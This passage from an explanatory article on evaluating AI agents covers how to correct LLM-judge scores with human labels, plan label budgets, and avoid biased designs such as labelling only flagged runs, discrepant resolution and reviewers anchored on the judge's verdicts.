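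On other tasks, newer judges still save few human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 comparisons between chat answers and matched the human preference 68% of the time. If each side wins equally often and there are no ties, ρ² is about 0.13 and each human label is worth 1.16 labels used without the judge. Human preferences are noisy, so a better judge might not raise this figure much.

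#### Planning a label budget

A team can use the same relationship to decide how many labels it needs. Let *n*\* be the number it would need without a judge, and *N* the number of runs that the judge grades. Rearranging Kim's formula gives

human labels needed = *n*\*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²*n*\*/*N*)

To bring the standard error in the example down to 2 points, the team would need 589 human labels without the judge and about 362 with it. In Kim's own example, ρ² is 0.7 and the target is the precision that 200 human labels would give. With 2,000 machine ratings, 65 human labels are enough, and more machine ratings can't bring that number below 60. With a ρ² of 0.1 and a target of 100 labels, doubling the machine ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed by just three.

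The team has to guess ρ² before it collects the labels. If a pilot study overestimates ρ², the team will collect too few labels, so Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. For pass-or-fail verdicts, these values correspond roughly to kappas of 0.6 and 0.43. The paper also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison. That is the minimum for the statistical methods to work properly, but the estimate may still be too imprecise to be useful. With 30 labels, the standard error in the example would be over 7 points.

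A team needs fewer human labels for the same precision if people grade a larger share of the runs on which the judge is unreliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge grades 500 items of a kind it predicts well (ρ² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts poorly (0.3). The best plan has people label 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. That makes 94 labels, whereas by the same formula a sample spread evenly across both kinds would need about 101. The savings reached 12.9% when the two kinds differed more, but barely exceeded 2% when they were closer. For many teams, a plain random sample is simpler and almost as good.

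It is riskier to use the labels collected so far to choose which runs to label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the team fixes its sampling plan in advance. Adaptive labelling therefore needs its own methods.

### Three designs that break the estimate

#### Labelling only what the judge flags

Teams that use routing already have human verdicts on the cases the judge found difficult, but correcting the score with those alone can bias it, because the gap between people and judge may be different on the other cases. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of its 10,000 verdicts as uncertain. The average gap is −0.30 on these and about −0.056 on the other 9,000, so it is −0.08 overall.

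The agent's true score is 62%. If the team labels 200 flagged runs and applies the 30-point gap it finds there to all the runs, it estimates a score of 70 − 30 = 40%. If it corrects only the flagged runs and trusts the judge on the rest, it estimates 67%, because the judge's confident errors remain. Labeling more flagged runs would only make the team more certain of a wrong answer. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the more reliable follow-up test.

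The team can still use its labels from routing if it also labels a random sample of the other runs. With 100 labels from each group, it weights each gap by the size of its group:

0.1 × (−0.30) + 0.9 × (−0.056) ≈ −0.08

Every run needs a known, nonzero chance of receiving a human label. If a team can't sample randomly, Arawjo still considers a corrected test worthwhile overall, but wants the team to disclose that the sample wasn't random and preferably to compare systems on the same items.

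#### Re-checking only the disagreements

Another common shortcut is to have one person and the judge grade everything, and to ask an expert only about the runs where they disagree. Suppose the two agree on 850 of 1,000 runs, and the expert sides with the judge on 90 of the other 150. The judge appears to be right on 850 + 90 = 940 runs, or 94%.

This assumes that every shared verdict is correct. If a tenth of them are wrong, the judge was right on only 765 + 90 = 855 runs, or 85.5%. The expert could not have found those 85 errors. Under this procedure, the judge's apparent accuracy is at least 85%, its rate of agreement with the first grader, whatever the expert decides.

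The same mistake has a long history in laboratory medicine. Researchers compared a new test with an established one and used a third test to settle the disagreements, which is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that this usually makes the new test look better than it is. The FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* singles out the practice in its discussion of inappropriate methods.

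*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a recent study of a test for respiratory infections, shows how to report such checks properly. The new test and the established one disagreed on 86 results, and a third test agreed with the new one on 55 of them (64%). The researchers reported this but didn't use it to change any results, noting that the third test was run only on the disagreements and could itself be wrong.

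In agent evaluation, the remedy is to also give the expert a random sample of the agreements, without marking which runs are agreements. If the expert finds 10 errors among 100 agreed verdicts, the rate of shared errors is probably between 5% and 17%, and the judge's accuracy between about 79% and 89%. Using an expert as a tiebreaker is still a legitimate way to reach good verdicts, but it is a mistake to treat those verdicts as the truth when measuring the judge.

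#### Labels from people who saw the verdict

Anchored labels damage the estimate even when the sample is perfectly random, because the correction consists of nothing but disagreements between people and the judge. If reviewers adopt the judge's verdict on a share *w* of the runs where they would otherwise have disagreed, and do so equally for passes and fails, then

average gap with visible verdicts = (1 − *w*) × average gap with blind grading

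In the running example, this has the following effect:

| Share of disagreements in which reviewers adopt the judge's verdict | Average gap | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind grading) | −0.08 | 62% | 2.9 points |
| 0.37 | −0.05 | 65% | 2.3 points |
| 0.75 | −0.02 | 68% | 1.5 points |
| 1 (rubber-stamping) | 0 | 70% | 0.5 points |

The 0.37 is the rough estimate for the TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels, and 0.75 is typical of the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's. The standard error shrinks along with the correction, so the result looks more trustworthy as it gets worse. At 0.75, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 71% and no longer includes the blind result of 62%. ρ² also rises from 0.40 to about 0.8, so by the planning formula the 200 labels would appear to be worth nearly 1,000.

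Some of this movement may be an improvement, but only blind grades could show how much.

Tuning the judge on the labelled runs shrinks the correction in a similar way, because it fits the judge to those labels and makes errors rarer on the sample than on the other runs. Arawjo considers it a violation even to adjust the prompt after looking through a few disagreements, and recommends setting aside separate runs for tuning before anyone looks at the data.

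Readers can't detect these problems from a score alone. Fiedler asks evaluators to report whether a score is corrected and by which method, whether the compared models share labels, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals. Arawjo adds the judge's exact version and prompt, how the team sampled runs for labelling, how well the human graders agreed and how the team combined their grades. Neither checklist explicitly includes whether the graders had seen the judge's verdicts. Evaluators should report this too, because readers couldn't learn it from the rest of the report.

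### What the human label stands for

All of these corrections replace the judge's average with a human one. If people and the judge both accept citations that don't quite support the claims, the gap between their verdicts on those runs is zero and the errors stay in the score. The corrected 62% estimates the share of runs these people would pass under these conditions, which may differ from the share that are good.

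The estimate also depends on which human verdict the team uses when experts disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that the team has a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Benchmarks reach a human verdict in different ways. In *iPrefBench*, only one person labelled each trajectory. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with people, has two reviewers label each item independently and a third decide where they differ. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personal agents, averages two blind scores.

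The choice can change the result by more than the standard error. Suppose every expert would pass the same 50% of an agent's runs and fail the same 30%. On each of the remaining 20%, an expert has a 60% chance of passing the run.

| What counts as a pass | Agent's pass rate |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen expert passes the run | 62% |
| At least two of three experts pass it | 63% |
| All three experts pass it | 54% |
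| Most of a very large panel passes it | 70% |

Each of these figures is correct under its own definition. If reports on the semiconductor shortage go to a single editor, the first definition describes what will happen to them. If one expert's objection is enough to stop a report, the third is more useful. Whether the judge is biased also depends on the definition, since a raw pass rate of 70% is eight points too high by the first and exactly right by the last. A team should therefore choose its definition before labelling and use it for every agent.

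Averaging several people's grades can also make a judge look better. For *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), three people rated each of 198 chatbot answers, and the judge agreed better with their average than they did with one another. The paper attributes this to averaging, which reduces the noise in individual ratings. The result doesn't show that the judge is better than a person, because the judge was compared with the average and each person with only one other person. The judge's correlation with the average was only 0.42 for helpfulness, and its square, 0.18, is below the level at which Arawjo would stop using a judge.

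In *PAST-Bench*, the two people's scores were within 0.25 of each other on 98% of 48 samples, while the judge's score was within 0.25 of their average on 69%. Because the people agreed so closely, most of the judge's disagreement with them must come from the judge's own errors, unless both people misread the rubric in the same way.

When a single expert's verdict defines the score and the number of labels is fixed, grading 200 runs once is better than grading 100 runs twice. Additional runs reduce the uncertainty from both the choice of runs and the choice of grader, provided experts are assigned to runs at random. But a team that labels every run only once can't tell how much its experts disagree, so it should have a second expert grade a random subset. If the two often differ, Arawjo advises against relying on a judge at all. Using a judge makes sense only when the quality to be measured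 is defined well enough for people to reach substantial agreement. Kim similarly restricts the method to cases where disagreement is noise around a clear standard. If the experts are applying different standards, more labels will only give a more precise average of those standards.
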